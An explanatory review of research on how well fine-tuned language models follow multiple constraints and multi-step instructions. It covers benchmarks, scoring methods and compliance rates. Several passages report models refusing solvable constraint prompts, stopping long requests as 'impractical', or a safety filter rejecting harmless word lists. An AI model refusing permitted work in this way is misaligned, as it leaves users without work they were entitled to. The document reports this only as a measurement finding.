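# Partial, multi-step and out-of-distribution instruction compliance in fine-tuned language models

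## Instructions, constraints and how compliance is measured

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a request, or prompt. After a model's initial training, developers fine-tune it (train it further) to follow the instructions in prompts. Fine-tuned models still often follow only some of the instructions in a prompt, which is called partial compliance. They also do worse on out-of-distribution instructions, which differ in some definite way from those used in training.

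Suppose a tenant pastes in the notes of a residents' meeting and writes: "Summarise these notes, then write an email to the landlord about the boiler. Keep the email under 120 words, give the date of the meeting, and finish with my number, 555 0142." The model returns a fair summary and a 134-word email that gives the date but ends with "Kind regards" instead of the phone number.

The whole task is to turn the notes into something the tenant can use. It has two steps, the summary and the email, and the word "then" puts them in order. The email must also meet three constraints: a length, a date and a closing phone number. The response completes both steps but meets only one of the three constraints.

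The response misses two instructions in different ways. It omits the phone number entirely, but it seems to attempt the length limit and fail, since the email is short but still over the limit. These two kinds of failure are sometimes hard to tell apart. A 400-word email could result from very bad counting or from the limit having no effect on the writing, and we can't tell which from the text alone. The distinction matters because a fix for miscounting would not help with an omitted phone number.

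### How a model comes to follow instructions

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Given the tenant's prompt, a model at this stage might well continue in the tenant's voice, adding a complaint about the lift, because such text could plausibly come next. Developers then use up to three further kinds of training to make the model answer the prompt instead.

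Supervised instruction tuning continues training a model on requests paired with good responses. Preference training takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses, a program checks them, and training makes the responses that earned a reward more likely.

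Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used both preference training and RLVR to train models to follow constraints. They appended constraints to ordinary requests and checked each constraint with a short program. For preference training, they collected responses from five models and paired a response that met every constraint in its prompt with one that missed at least one. For RLVR, the model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and each response's reward was a weighted sum over its constraints. With equal weights, a response that meets three of four constraints earns three quarters of the full reward under RLVR, but in the preference data it can only be the rejected example.

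### Scoring with programs, and IFEval

Measuring compliance requires deciding whether a response meets each constraint. Researchers do this with either a verifier (a short program that returns pass or fail) or an LLM judge (a second language model that evaluates the response).

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for checking compliance with programs. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint that a program can check, including word counts, required and forbidden keywords, all-lowercase text, a ban on commas and an exact closing phrase. To create the 541 prompts, the Google team attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand.

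One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer in fewer than 487 words. The verifier only counts the words, so a short enough response passes even if it names the wrong person. The main gap in any score from verifiers is that it covers only the parts of a request that code can check, which leaves out tone, audience and whether the answer is true.

Verifiers also make mistakes on the constraints they are designed to check. If a prompt demands the ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks make a simple text match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score beside the strict one. For the loose score, the program also checks versions of the response with the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and it accepts the response if any version passes.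 The bolded postscript then passes, but an overlong response can also pass wrongly if removing a line brings it within the limit.

Audits suggest that verifiers wrongly fail responses more often than they wrongly pass them. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, human checkers reviewed 100 verdicts and agreed with 92; in the other eight, the program had failed a compliant response. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), after the researchers fixed a bug that counted a line of code formatting as a title, 18 of 19 audited verifiers matched human labels exactly and the other was too strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the programs that assign rewards in RLVR, reports the same tendency in mathematics. When rule-based checkers accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. Those figures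 are for mathematical answers and do not carry over to constraints. Verifier scores probably understate compliance slightly.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists several flawed IFEval items. One requires the "#" character at least four times, but the original checker could count only the letters a to z. Another requires the model to repeat a sentence word for word, including its commas, and also to avoid commas. No response can do both, so the highest possible score on the original test is slightly below 100%.

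Strong models now come close to the maximum score on IFEval. When the benchmark appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint in 76.9% of the prompts under strict scoring. A year later, *Eureka* (2024) evaluated nine models and found that the stronger ones approached 100% in some categories, such as the language of the response. Pyatkin and colleagues tracked Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, through its training. It scored 72.8 on IFEval after supervised tuning, 81.1 after preference training and 82.4 after a first round of RLVR. A separate RLVR run aimed at constraints raised the preference-trained version from 81.1 to 92.2. That run trained on IFEval's own 25 constraint types, among others, so the gain is weak evidence of better instruction following in general. The same model did far worse on IFBench, the team's benchmark of unfamiliar constraints.

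*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models as "near perfect" on IFEval. The technical reports it cites date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models probably do no worse. A high IFEval score shows that a model can handle a few familiar constraints at a time, but it no longer helps much in telling strong models apart.

### Scoring with language models

A person or a model has to read a response to judge whether its tone is polite or its summary captures the main points. The usual method comes from *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), which splits each instruction into yes/no questions. One prompt asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from different customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. One of the eight questions for this prompt is whether every review is one sentence long,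 so a single two-sentence review makes the answer no. The benchmark has 500 instructions and 2,250 questions. Human experts agreed with one another more often on these questions than on overall scores from one to five, especially for the harder instructions. Qin and colleagues then used GPT-4 to answer the questions in bulk.

A model used to judge compliance can itself be wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built pairs of responses in which one followed the instruction and the other strayed from it but read better, for instance because it had a livelier tone. GPT-4 with a plain prompt chose correctly on 73.1% of these pairs, where chance is 50%. Human experts agreed with each other on 94% of the whole benchmark.

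GPT-4's successors also have trouble judging compliance. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with human labels on 653 constraints, each marked as met, partly met or not met. The judges, which ranged from small open models to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label on 77% to 86% of constraints. A judge that always answered "met" would match 85%, because 555 of the constraints were met. A judge can score below that and still be more useful, because it catches some real failures. But all the judges were weakest on partly met constraints and tended to label them as fully met, which is a problem for studies of partial compliance.

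Some of the checks given to judges could be done by a program instead. For example, one instruction in Lee and colleagues' set asks for two sentences without the letter "e". A one-line program could detect that the response breaks this rule, since it has a fox hopping "near a lone tree".

Changing the judge can also move a score by more than the gap between two models. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three judges mark one small model's responses to an existing benchmark. The responses scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as judge and 80% with GPT-4o. When each judge checked one requirement at a time and wrote out its reasons first, the range narrowed to 62–74%, but this took a separate call for every requirement.

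Pan and colleagues also assembled a deliberately hard set from requirements on which several judges had disagreed. GPT-4o, a standard judge in this field, reached a balanced accuracy of 56% on this set. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet requirements, so guessing gives 50%. The reference labels come from two other language models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, in the cases where both agreed, so o3's own score of 85% is not independent evidence that it is a good judge.

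Newer judges still differ in the scores they give, but by less. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B mark the same responses from 14 models. Changing the judge shifted a model's score by 7.1 points on average but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 96% of single requirements, but because about 90% of requirements pass whoever is judging, much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.53 and 0.64, which is only moderate.

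Rankings of models scored by the same judge are thus fairly reliable, but a percentage from a judge is not reliable on its own, and neither is a comparison between papers that used different judges. Programs are better than judges at checking the constraints they can handle. Some researchers, including Vasileva (2026) in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, now use only programs, arguing that judges themselves become less reliable when there are many constraints.

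### The per-constraint rate and the joint rate

Once every constraint has a verdict, there are two natural ways to add the verdicts up. Suppose a test has *N* responses and response *i* has *mᵢ* constraints. Let *rᵢⱼ* be 1 if response *i* meets its *j*-th constraint and 0 if it does not. The per-constraint rate is the share of all individual constraints that the responses meet:

$$\text{per-constraint rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i}$$

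The joint rate is the share of responses that meet every constraint in their prompt:

$$\text{joint rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula equals 1 if every verdict for that response is 1, and 0 otherwise. The tenant's email meets one constraint out of three, so its per-constraint rate is 33% and its joint rate is 0%.

The names of these measures vary between papers. Zhou and colleagues use the terms instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, Xu and colleagues use constraint-level and task-level pass rates, and Qin and colleagues call the per-constraint rate the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio.

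Neither the per-constraint rate nor the joint rate determines the other, because the joint rate also depends on how failures cluster within responses. Suppose ten responses have four constraints each, and five of the forty constraints fail. The per-constraint rate is 35/40, or 87.5%. The joint rate is lowest, at 50%, when the five failures fall in five different responses, leaving five that meet every constraint. It is highest, at 80%, when the failures fall in only two responses, the fewest that can contain five failures at four constraints each.

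Which rate matters depends on how the response is used. A person who will edit an email anyway cares about roughly how many things need fixing. If software sends the email unedited, one missed instruction is enough to spoil it, so only the joint rate measures how often the system works.

On IFEval, where prompts have at most three constraints, the percentage of constraints a model satisfies is fairly close to the percentage of prompts in which it satisfies every constraint. GPT-4's strict scores in 2023 were 83.6% by constraint and 76.9% by prompt. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 55.8% and 43.1% on the same test, a gap nearly twice as wide.

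## How compliance falls as constraints are added

IFEval puts at most three constraints in a prompt, so it doesn't measure compliance with ten or twenty. In tests with longer lists, models become somewhat less likely to meet each constraint as more are added, and much less likely to meet all of them.

### The same task with one to ten instructions

The clearest demonstration comes from older models. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and wrote ten versions of each, with one to ten added instructions. Their benchmark, ManyIFEval, keeps 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types. They removed types that models rarely satisfied or that combine badly with others, listed the conflicts among the rest, and combined only instructions that a single response can satisfy. Because the tasks are the same at every instruction count, harder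 tasks can't explain a lower score with ten instructions.

GPT-4o met a single instruction 94% of the time. With ten in the prompt, it still met 85% of them, but it met all ten in only 21% of responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate for individual instructions fell only from 95% to 93%, yet it met all ten in just 48% of responses. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, met 55% of individual instructions when given ten and never met all ten. The best performer was o3-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. At its highest effort setting, it met 98% of individual instructions when given ten and met all ten in 78% of responses.

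If GPT-4o followed each of ten instructions 94% of the time, and failures were independent, it would follow all ten in 0.94¹⁰, or 54%, of responses. With the 85% measured in the ten-instruction prompts, the same calculation gives 20%, close to the measured 21%. Most of the fall in full compliance therefore comes from having ten chances to fail, but the small drop from 94% to 85% per instruction also has a large effect because it compounds across all ten.

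Harada and colleagues ran this comparison on six models, using a separate success rate for each type of instruction. They estimated the rate at which models followed all ten instructions in a prompt by multiplying the individual success rates. The estimate was off by an average of 34 percentage points when those rates came from single-instruction prompts, but by only 2 points when they came from ten-instruction prompts.

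The second method is accurate but of limited use, because measuring the rates at ten instructions already requires running the test at ten. To predict joint rates from fewer measurements, the team fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating a probability, with the number of instructions as its only input. Its average error in predicting the joint rate at ten instructions was 3 points when fitted on prompts with up to nine instructions, 9 points with up to seven, and 15 points with up to five. About 500 responses per model were enough for a stable estimate, including for combinations of instructions not used in the fitting. A developer can thus use a modest sample to estimate joint rates between the instruction counts tested or one instruction beyond them, but tests with five constraints are a poor guide to compliance with ten.

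ManyIFEval gives another reason to check long lists of instructions with programs rather than LLM judges. On prompts with five instructions, GPT-4o judged that 82% of responses followed all of them, while the programs found that 57% did. With ten instructions, the figures were 66% and 21%. A study that relied on GPT-4o would therefore have measured a decline of 16 percentage points instead of 36.

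### Up to twelve constraints on newer models

Vasileva's August 2026 preprint raised the number of constraints to twelve and tested mostly newer models. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), has 36 types of constraint. Some concern words or letters, such as a ban on a particular word. Others set the number of paragraphs, require sentences in alphabetical order, or require the solution to a logic puzzle in JSON, a strict machine-readable data format.

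A program writes the prompts. It picks a topic and a set of constraint types, fills in values such as the forbidden letter, and shuffles the order. It rejects combinations that it can show are impossible. For instance, six sentences of at least ten words each can't fit in a response of exactly 50 words. At twelve constraints, the program rejects about 98% of random combinations. Its checks cover only pairs of constraints and a few larger groups, so some of the long prompts that pass could still be unsolvable. The ranges of values are the same for every prompt length, so longer prompts have more constraints but not stricter ones.

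Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, and verifiers made 369,753 checks on the responses. If *k* is the number of constraints in a prompt, the average per-constraint rate closely follows this curve:

$$\text{per-constraint rate}(k) = 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

A constraint on its own passes about 72% of the time, and each added constraint multiplies the per-constraint pass rate by 0.922. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with one to eight constraints, and its predictions for nine to twelve were off by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The joint rate, at which all constraints in a prompt pass, falls much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. Choosing easy constraints only delays the fall. The joint rate starts at 94% for prompts made from the easiest third of constraints and 44% for those made from the hardest third, but both are down to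 about 1.5% somewhere between nine and twelve constraints.

The smooth average covers very different models:

| Model | Per-constraint rate at 1 | at 4 | at 8 | at 12 | Joint rate first below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 constraints |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 constraints |
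| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 constraints |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 constraints |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 constraint |

For 12 of the 15 models, the joint rate drops below half at three constraints or fewer. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus fit the preprint's headline claim that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints. The claim also requires calling a model reliable when nearly half of its responses fail.

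The curve also describes individual models poorly. GPT-5.5's compliance rate fell by a relative 2.7% with each added constraint up to eight. If that trend had continued, the model would have met about 73% of constraints when given twelve, but it met 53%.

Some of the differences between models come from the test conditions. Most models were limited to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per response, and a reasoning model could use much of that on its working. Claude 4.7 Opus had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and with it ranked second of the fifteen models instead of tenth. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher limit in a side experiment, the number of constraints at which its joint rate fell below half rose from three to five, so the token limit explains part of its steep decline in the table.

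Models also had to wrap the final answer in a pair of tags so that the verifiers would score only that answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 47% of responses. When the tags were missing, the verifiers scored the whole text, including any reasoning. A sentence of reasoning could then break a letter ban or word count that the answer itself met, so a single failure to follow instructions, omitting the tags, could be counted as several.

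Refusals have a similar effect. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on solvable prompts were refusals, often with the explanation that the constraints could not all be met. The share was 17% for GPT-5.5 and below 1% for the Llama models. Of GPT-5.2's 493 failures on the forbidden-letter constraint, 443 were refusals whose explanation used the letter. A refusal is easier for a user to notice than a missed constraint in a fluent essay.

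An audit of the verifiers found four kinds of programming error, and Vasileva fixed three before the final analysis. The fourth affects a puzzle about putting items in order, where about 27% of the failures in a sample of near misses were correct answers. The verifiers also passed some answers they should have failed. On a constraint that asks for a certain number of code blocks, 82% of the passes contained empty blocks.

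These problems cast doubt on CSE's ranking of models and its exact rates. The decline itself is better supported, because it also appears in GPT-5.5 and the Llama models, even though they seldom refused and the Llama models always used the tags.

### Why the average rates cannot be multiplied

At eight constraints, CSE's average per-constraint rate is 40.7%. Multiplying the rates as before gives an expected joint rate of 0.407⁸, or about 0.08%, but the measured joint rate is 5.7%, roughly 75 times as high. The same method predicted GPT-4o's joint rate on ManyIFEval almost perfectly.

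The main difference is that 40.7% is an average over fifteen unequal models. Suppose one model meets each constraint 90% of the time and another meets each one 10% of the time. Their average is 50%, which gives an estimate of 0.5⁸, or 0.4%, for the share of responses that meet all eight constraints. The first model would actually meet all eight in 43% of its responses and the second in almost none, so the average joint rate is about 21.5%. Strong models produce nearly all the complete successes, so averaging the rates first underestimates the joint rate.

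Doing the multiplication separately for each of the fifteen models and then averaging the results gives about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that average, because its rate of 80.2% gives a joint rate of 17%.

Constraints within a prompt also differ in difficulty, but this has the opposite effect. If a prompt has two constraints that pass 90% and 10% of the time, the average is again 50%, and squaring it gives 25%. The real chance of meeting both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Differences in difficulty within a prompt therefore make the simple multiplication overestimate compliance, so they can't explain why the measured rate is higher than 1.5%.

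Failures also cluster within responses, because a refusal or an exhausted token allowance tends to fail most of a prompt's constraints at once. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, shows this clustering. On prompts with six constraints, it met 85.8% of the constraints. If failures were independent, it would have met all six in 40% of responses, but it did so in at least 50%.

Vasileva also compares the rate at which models meet every constraint in a prompt with the rate predicted if constraints failed independently, and reports that models exceeded the prediction by 26 points at one constraint and by about 1 point at eleven and twelve. The gap at one constraint probably arises because the prediction uses each constraint's average rate across prompts with any number of constraints, which is far below its rate when it is the only one. The gap can't come from constraints helping each other, because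 there is only one. Vasileva attributes the effect to base rates.

### Hundreds and thousands of required words

Other tests suggest that models can follow hundreds of instructions, or even thousands. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report while following between 10 and 500 instructions. Each instruction was to include one exact word, taken from company filings with the US financial regulator. A program searched the report for each word. The team reran the prompt if a model refused, returned a bare list of the words or wrote something incoherent, so the scores describe reports that passed these checks.

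The best model included 68% of the words at 500. This is a per-constraint rate, and the benchmark, called IFScale, reports no joint rate. The decline took three forms:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, both reasoning models, stayed close to perfect up to 150 words or more and then began to fall.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily over the whole range.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply at first and then levelled off, with the models in this group ending at about 7% to 15%.

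Most failures at high constraint counts were omissions. With 500 required words, Llama 4 Scout omitted a word about 35 times as often as it used a near variant, such as "accountable" for "accountability". Length was part of the difficulty for some models. At that count, o3's reports were only about 1,500 tokens long, so it would have had to include about one required word for every three tokens.

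The original test is too easy for newer models. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) describes a rerun from May 2026. Arize, which sells software for monitoring and testing AI systems, published its own results in a blog post with the data and code. It first repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar curves, within 3 points at low word counts and about 10 points at 500 words. When it tested current models, they included all 500 words, so it enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000.

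GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words when given up to 5,000, except for a dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, but beyond that it often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words at 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

Some of the failures had little to do with keeping track of words. Claude's safety filter rejected many prompts because long random lists tended to contain alarming combinations, so Arize had to screen the vocabulary and retry often before it could plot a compliance curve. At very high counts, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway with a message that the request was impractical. The evidence for the headline result is also thin, since the project made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5, including trial runs. Even so, the best model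 missed a third of 500 words in 2025 and now misses none, an improvement too large for noise to explain.

On Vasileva's test, the joint rates of all four of these newer models fell below half at between three and seven constraints. The two results are compatible partly because the scores measure different things. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 of them, so the share of reports with every word may have been close to zero. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the newer models included every word when given 500.

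The kind of constraint matters more than the number of constraints. A required word has to appear only once, and nothing the model writes later can undo it. Required words also rarely conflict with each other when the report can be any length. An exact word count depends on every word in the response, so anything the model adds to meet another constraint can break it.

In CSE, a requirement to include a list of words was met 98% of the time when it was the only constraint, and 80% of the time on average over prompts of all lengths. For an acrostic, in which the first letters of the sentences spell a given word, the rate was 99% alone and only 50% on average. Relative to its starting rate, compliance with constraints on structure, such as exact counts of words or paragraphs, fell twice as fast per added constraint as compliance with constraints on letters and words. Required words were among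 the four or five types, out of 36, for which compliance fell most slowly.

The number of instructions a model can follow depends on the kind of instruction. Arize treats required words as a proxy for instructions of every kind, which it acknowledges is unproven, and concludes that developers can now write prompts with very long lists of rules. That conclusion may be right for rules that each call for one separate item. CSE gives no support for extending it to rules that all govern the same text, such as rules about its length, its layout and the form of every sentence.

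### Accumulation and interference

Vasileva attributes the fall in compliance to accumulation, meaning that each added constraint is another chance to fail and these chances compound. *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, also from August 2026, attributes it mainly to interference, meaning that meeting certain constraints makes others harder to meet.

To test for interference, Vasileva measured whether pairs of constraints tend to fail together. Let *A* and *B* be the events that a response meets each of two constraints. The phi coefficient is the correlation between them:

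$$\varphi = \frac{P(A \cap B) - P(A)\,P(B)}{\sqrt{P(A)\,(1-P(A))\,P(B)\,(1-P(B))}}$$

Vasileva measured the association between passing one constraint and passing another. The measure is 0 if the two are unrelated and positive if they tend to pass or fail together. Vasileva computed it only from prompts that contained both constraints, comparing prompts of equal length. Across 601 pairs of constraints, the mean was 0.067, and more than half the pairs were within 0.05 of zero.

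The few strong correlations were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the response. For example, the acrostic and the exact sentence count had a coefficient of 0.50. An acrostic on a five-letter word needs five sentences, so a response with six breaks both constraints. A negative coefficient would mean that passing one constraint went with failing the other, and only one pair had a coefficient below −0.05. Vasileva concludes that no choice of constraints would avoid the decline, and that the only real remedy is to make models better at each one.

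However, failures are less independent than the correlation of 0.067 suggests. Eight constraints form 28 pairs, so weak correlations can add up. If each constraint passed 40.7% of the time and every pair had a correlation of 0.067, the beta-binomial, a standard model for correlated outcomes, would give a joint pass rate of about 0.5%, six times the rate for fully independent failures. The preprint also takes the median over models for each pair, which gives little weight to the few models that often refused or ran out of tokens and so failed many constraints at once.

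*Instruction Stacking Collapse* tested three models on prompts containing up to twenty instructions, chosen at random from a set of 22 that programs can check. Given one instruction, the models followed it about 96% of the time. Given twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

The researchers then tested all 231 pairs of instructions. For each pair, they compared the rate at which a model followed both instructions with the product of its success rates on each one alone. The instruction to output valid JSON caused the most conflicts. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini returned valid JSON but failed four others: all-lowercase text, a title of at most ten words, a section headed "Assumptions" and a closing summary line.

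Only two of the four instructions are impossible to meet once the response is JSON, although the researchers describe all four that way. Nothing can come after the JSON without making it invalid, and a formatted heading can't appear inside it. GPT-5-mini failed the other two instructions but could have met them, because JSON allows lowercase text and the response could have started with a bracket on its own line, which the program would have counted as a very short title.

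The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their measures detect different things. Vasileva's measure detects constraints that fail in the same responses, but it can miss a constraint that fails more often across all responses because another one is present. For example, suppose a model asked for both valid JSON and a heading always produces the JSON and always omits the heading. Compared with the success rates for each instruction alone, this is the strongest conflict possible. But neither outcome varies across these responses, so there is no correlation to compute.

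CSE screens out impossible combinations of instructions as far as it can, while the other study leaves them in on the grounds that nobody screens real prompts. That study lists 15 pairs that no response can satisfy, nine of them involving JSON. A prompt with 20 of the 22 instructions has an 82% chance of containing any given pair (20 × 19)/(22 × 21), so it will contain about 12 of the 15 on average. No response to any of these prompts could meet every instruction, because at least three impossible pairs remain whichever two instructions are missing.

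The number of impossible pairs also grows faster than the number of instructions. On average, a prompt with five instructions has fewer than one such pair, a prompt with twelve has about four, and a prompt with twenty has about twelve. The test's design therefore causes part of the steepening decline that the researchers report.

Dropping four instructions (JSON, lowercase text, the code fence around the response and one of two contradictory length limits) would resolve all 15 impossible pairs, so a model that chose well could still follow at least 16 of the 20 instructions. A model that commits to JSON is limited to about 60%, because about eight of the other instructions become impossible. GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below either limit, so impossible pairs and a bad choice between them can't account for it.

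Excluding the 15 impossible pairs, the researchers say that about 12% of the remaining 216 conflict, meaning that a model could follow both instructions but fails far more often than its success rates on each one alone predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 26 such pairs, or 12.0%, but the 95% confidence interval printed beside that count runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, which excludes the estimate. A standard interval for 26 out of 216 would run from about 8% to 16%. The printed interval may belong to a different way of counting conflicts, since the researchers say that the number depends on the significance test. The same table lists 23 conflicts for GPT-5-mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so roughly a tenth to a sixth of pairs conflict, though the exact share is uncertain.

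At least some of these conflicts are real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write exactly five bullet points or include a section listing assumptions, but it never did both in one response, probably because it wrote the assumptions as extra bullets. A response with three bullets in the main text and two under "Assumptions" would have met both instructions.

Harada and colleagues found a similar case in a second benchmark, which adds up to six style rules to short programming tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when this was the only rule, but 2% of the time when the other five were added. One of the five requires the text of a software licence, whose long sentences may explain the drop, though the study doesn't isolate the cause. GPT-4o didn't show this drop and met all six rules in 68% of its programs.

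Conflicts between pairs of instructions do not explain the largest decline, however. GPT-5-mini's compliance fell furthest of the three models, although it had the fewest conflicting pairs, and *Instruction Stacking Collapse* attributes the fall to the accumulation of instructions. Some instructions can also make others easier to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 42 pairs together more often than expected, compared with 41 conflicting pairs, including the impossible ones. A request for named sources was followed more often alongside many other instructions, perhaps because a required section provides a place for the sources.

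Accumulation alone explains why the joint rate is so much lower than the per-constraint rate, but not why the per-constraint rate also falls. If constraints had no effect on one another, each would pass as often in a prompt of eight as it does alone, but in CSE the average drops from about 72% to 41%. Refusals and token limits account for some of this drop. Much of the rest probably comes from diffuse interference, in which many constraints limit the same few sentences and each leaves less freedom for the others. Screening out impossible combinations doesn't remove this interference, and correlations between failures would not reveal it.

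The effect seems to depend on the model and the constraints. On ManyIFEval's compatible and fairly easy instructions, o3-mini at high effort met 98% of individual instructions whether it was given two or ten. It met all ten together 78% of the time, close to the 82% that accumulation alone would give. Accumulation therefore explains nearly all of the fall in joint compliance for a strong model with compatible constraints. Interference also matters when demanding constraints all restrict the same short text.

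### What models give up when constraints contradict each other

A separate part of CSE contains 444 prompts whose constraints no response can fully satisfy. Vasileva built them to find out which constraint a model meets when it can't meet them all. The verifiers never scored a response to these prompts as meeting every constraint, which is some evidence that they don't pass responses they should fail.

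Some prompts contain two constraints that directly contradict each other. When a prompt bans a letter and also requires words that contain it, models include the required words in 73% to 100% of cases and respect the ban in at most 7%. They still include the words in 82% to 89% of cases when the prompt has four to eight constraints. But when one constraint forbids digits and another requires numbers written in digits, models obey the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and almost never supply the numbers.

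Models therefore don't consistently follow bans more or less often than requirements. How hard each constraint is to maintain over a whole response may predict compliance better. Digits are easy to leave out of a text, but avoiding a common letter requires checking every word. The required words only have to appear once each.

The same pattern appears in the larger sets of incompatible constraints, which make up most of the impossible prompts. Across all the impossible prompts, models avoided a forbidden word 93% of the time and included the required words 61% of the time. They hit an exact word count in 3% of cases and an exact character count in 1%. Exact counts are also among the constraints that models fail most often in solvable prompts, so the low figures don't necessarily mean that models sacrificed them to meet other constraints.

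Two prompts fit this pattern less well. One bans the letter "r" and asks for a ranking of animals whose names all contain it, such as rabbit and raven. Models ranked the animals correctly in 33% of cases and followed the ban in 7%, although in ordinary prompts compliance with the ranking falls more than compliance with the ban as constraints are added. The other prompt requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one but forbids using any word twice. Models met the first requirement in 62% of cases and the second in 2%.

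Vasileva suggests that models keep following whichever constraint took more planning. A simpler explanation is that the ranking and the chain are tasks with a visible product, while the bans are background conditions that one mistake can break. Each of the two results comes from only three prompts, too few to decide between these explanations.

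## Instructions made of several steps

The constraints in the previous section all applied to the same piece of text. Many prompts ask for several tasks in order, as the tenant did when asking for a summary and then an email. The word "then" doesn't show whether the email depends on the summary. The tenant's email draws only on the meeting notes, so a model could write it first without harm. If the email had to quote the summary, it would repeat any mistake in the quoted text.

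Order can also matter when no step uses the result of another. In *FireBench* (2026), a model plays a customer-support agent and must ask for 10 to 15 details in a set sequence, one per turn. Asking in a different order could collect the same details but would break the procedure.

### Why later steps score lower when steps depend on each other

Suppose a model performs each step of a six-step prompt correctly 90% of the time when given correct input. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all six steps succeed is 0.9⁶, or 53%, whether or not later steps use the results of earlier ones.

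Dependence changes the scores of the individual steps. If the steps are separate, each comes out right 90% of the time. If each needs the result of the one before, step *k* comes out right only when all the steps up to it succeed:

$$P(\text{step } k \text{ correct}) = 0.9^{\,k}$$

If an instruction has six steps and an error in one makes all later steps wrong, a model that performs each step correctly 90% of the time when the earlier steps are right will get the first step right 90% of the time, the third 73% and the sixth 53%. The average across the six steps is 70%. This effect, called error propagation, can make a model seem to neglect later steps even though it performs every step equally well.

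### Skipping the first of two steps

Models can also fail a short sequence by leaving out a step. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with Sequential Instructions*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 common-sense questions and asked them to repeat each question and then answer it. The researchers read the responses and recorded which steps each model attempted. A wrong answer counted as an attempt, so the figures measure omission rather than accuracy.

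| Model | Fine-tuning data | Repeated | Answered | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 94% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 41% | 20% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 64% | 56% | 45% |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 33% | 69% | 27% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Meta's private data | 42% | 89% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Meta's private data | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | sequential instructions | 96% | 95% | 95% |

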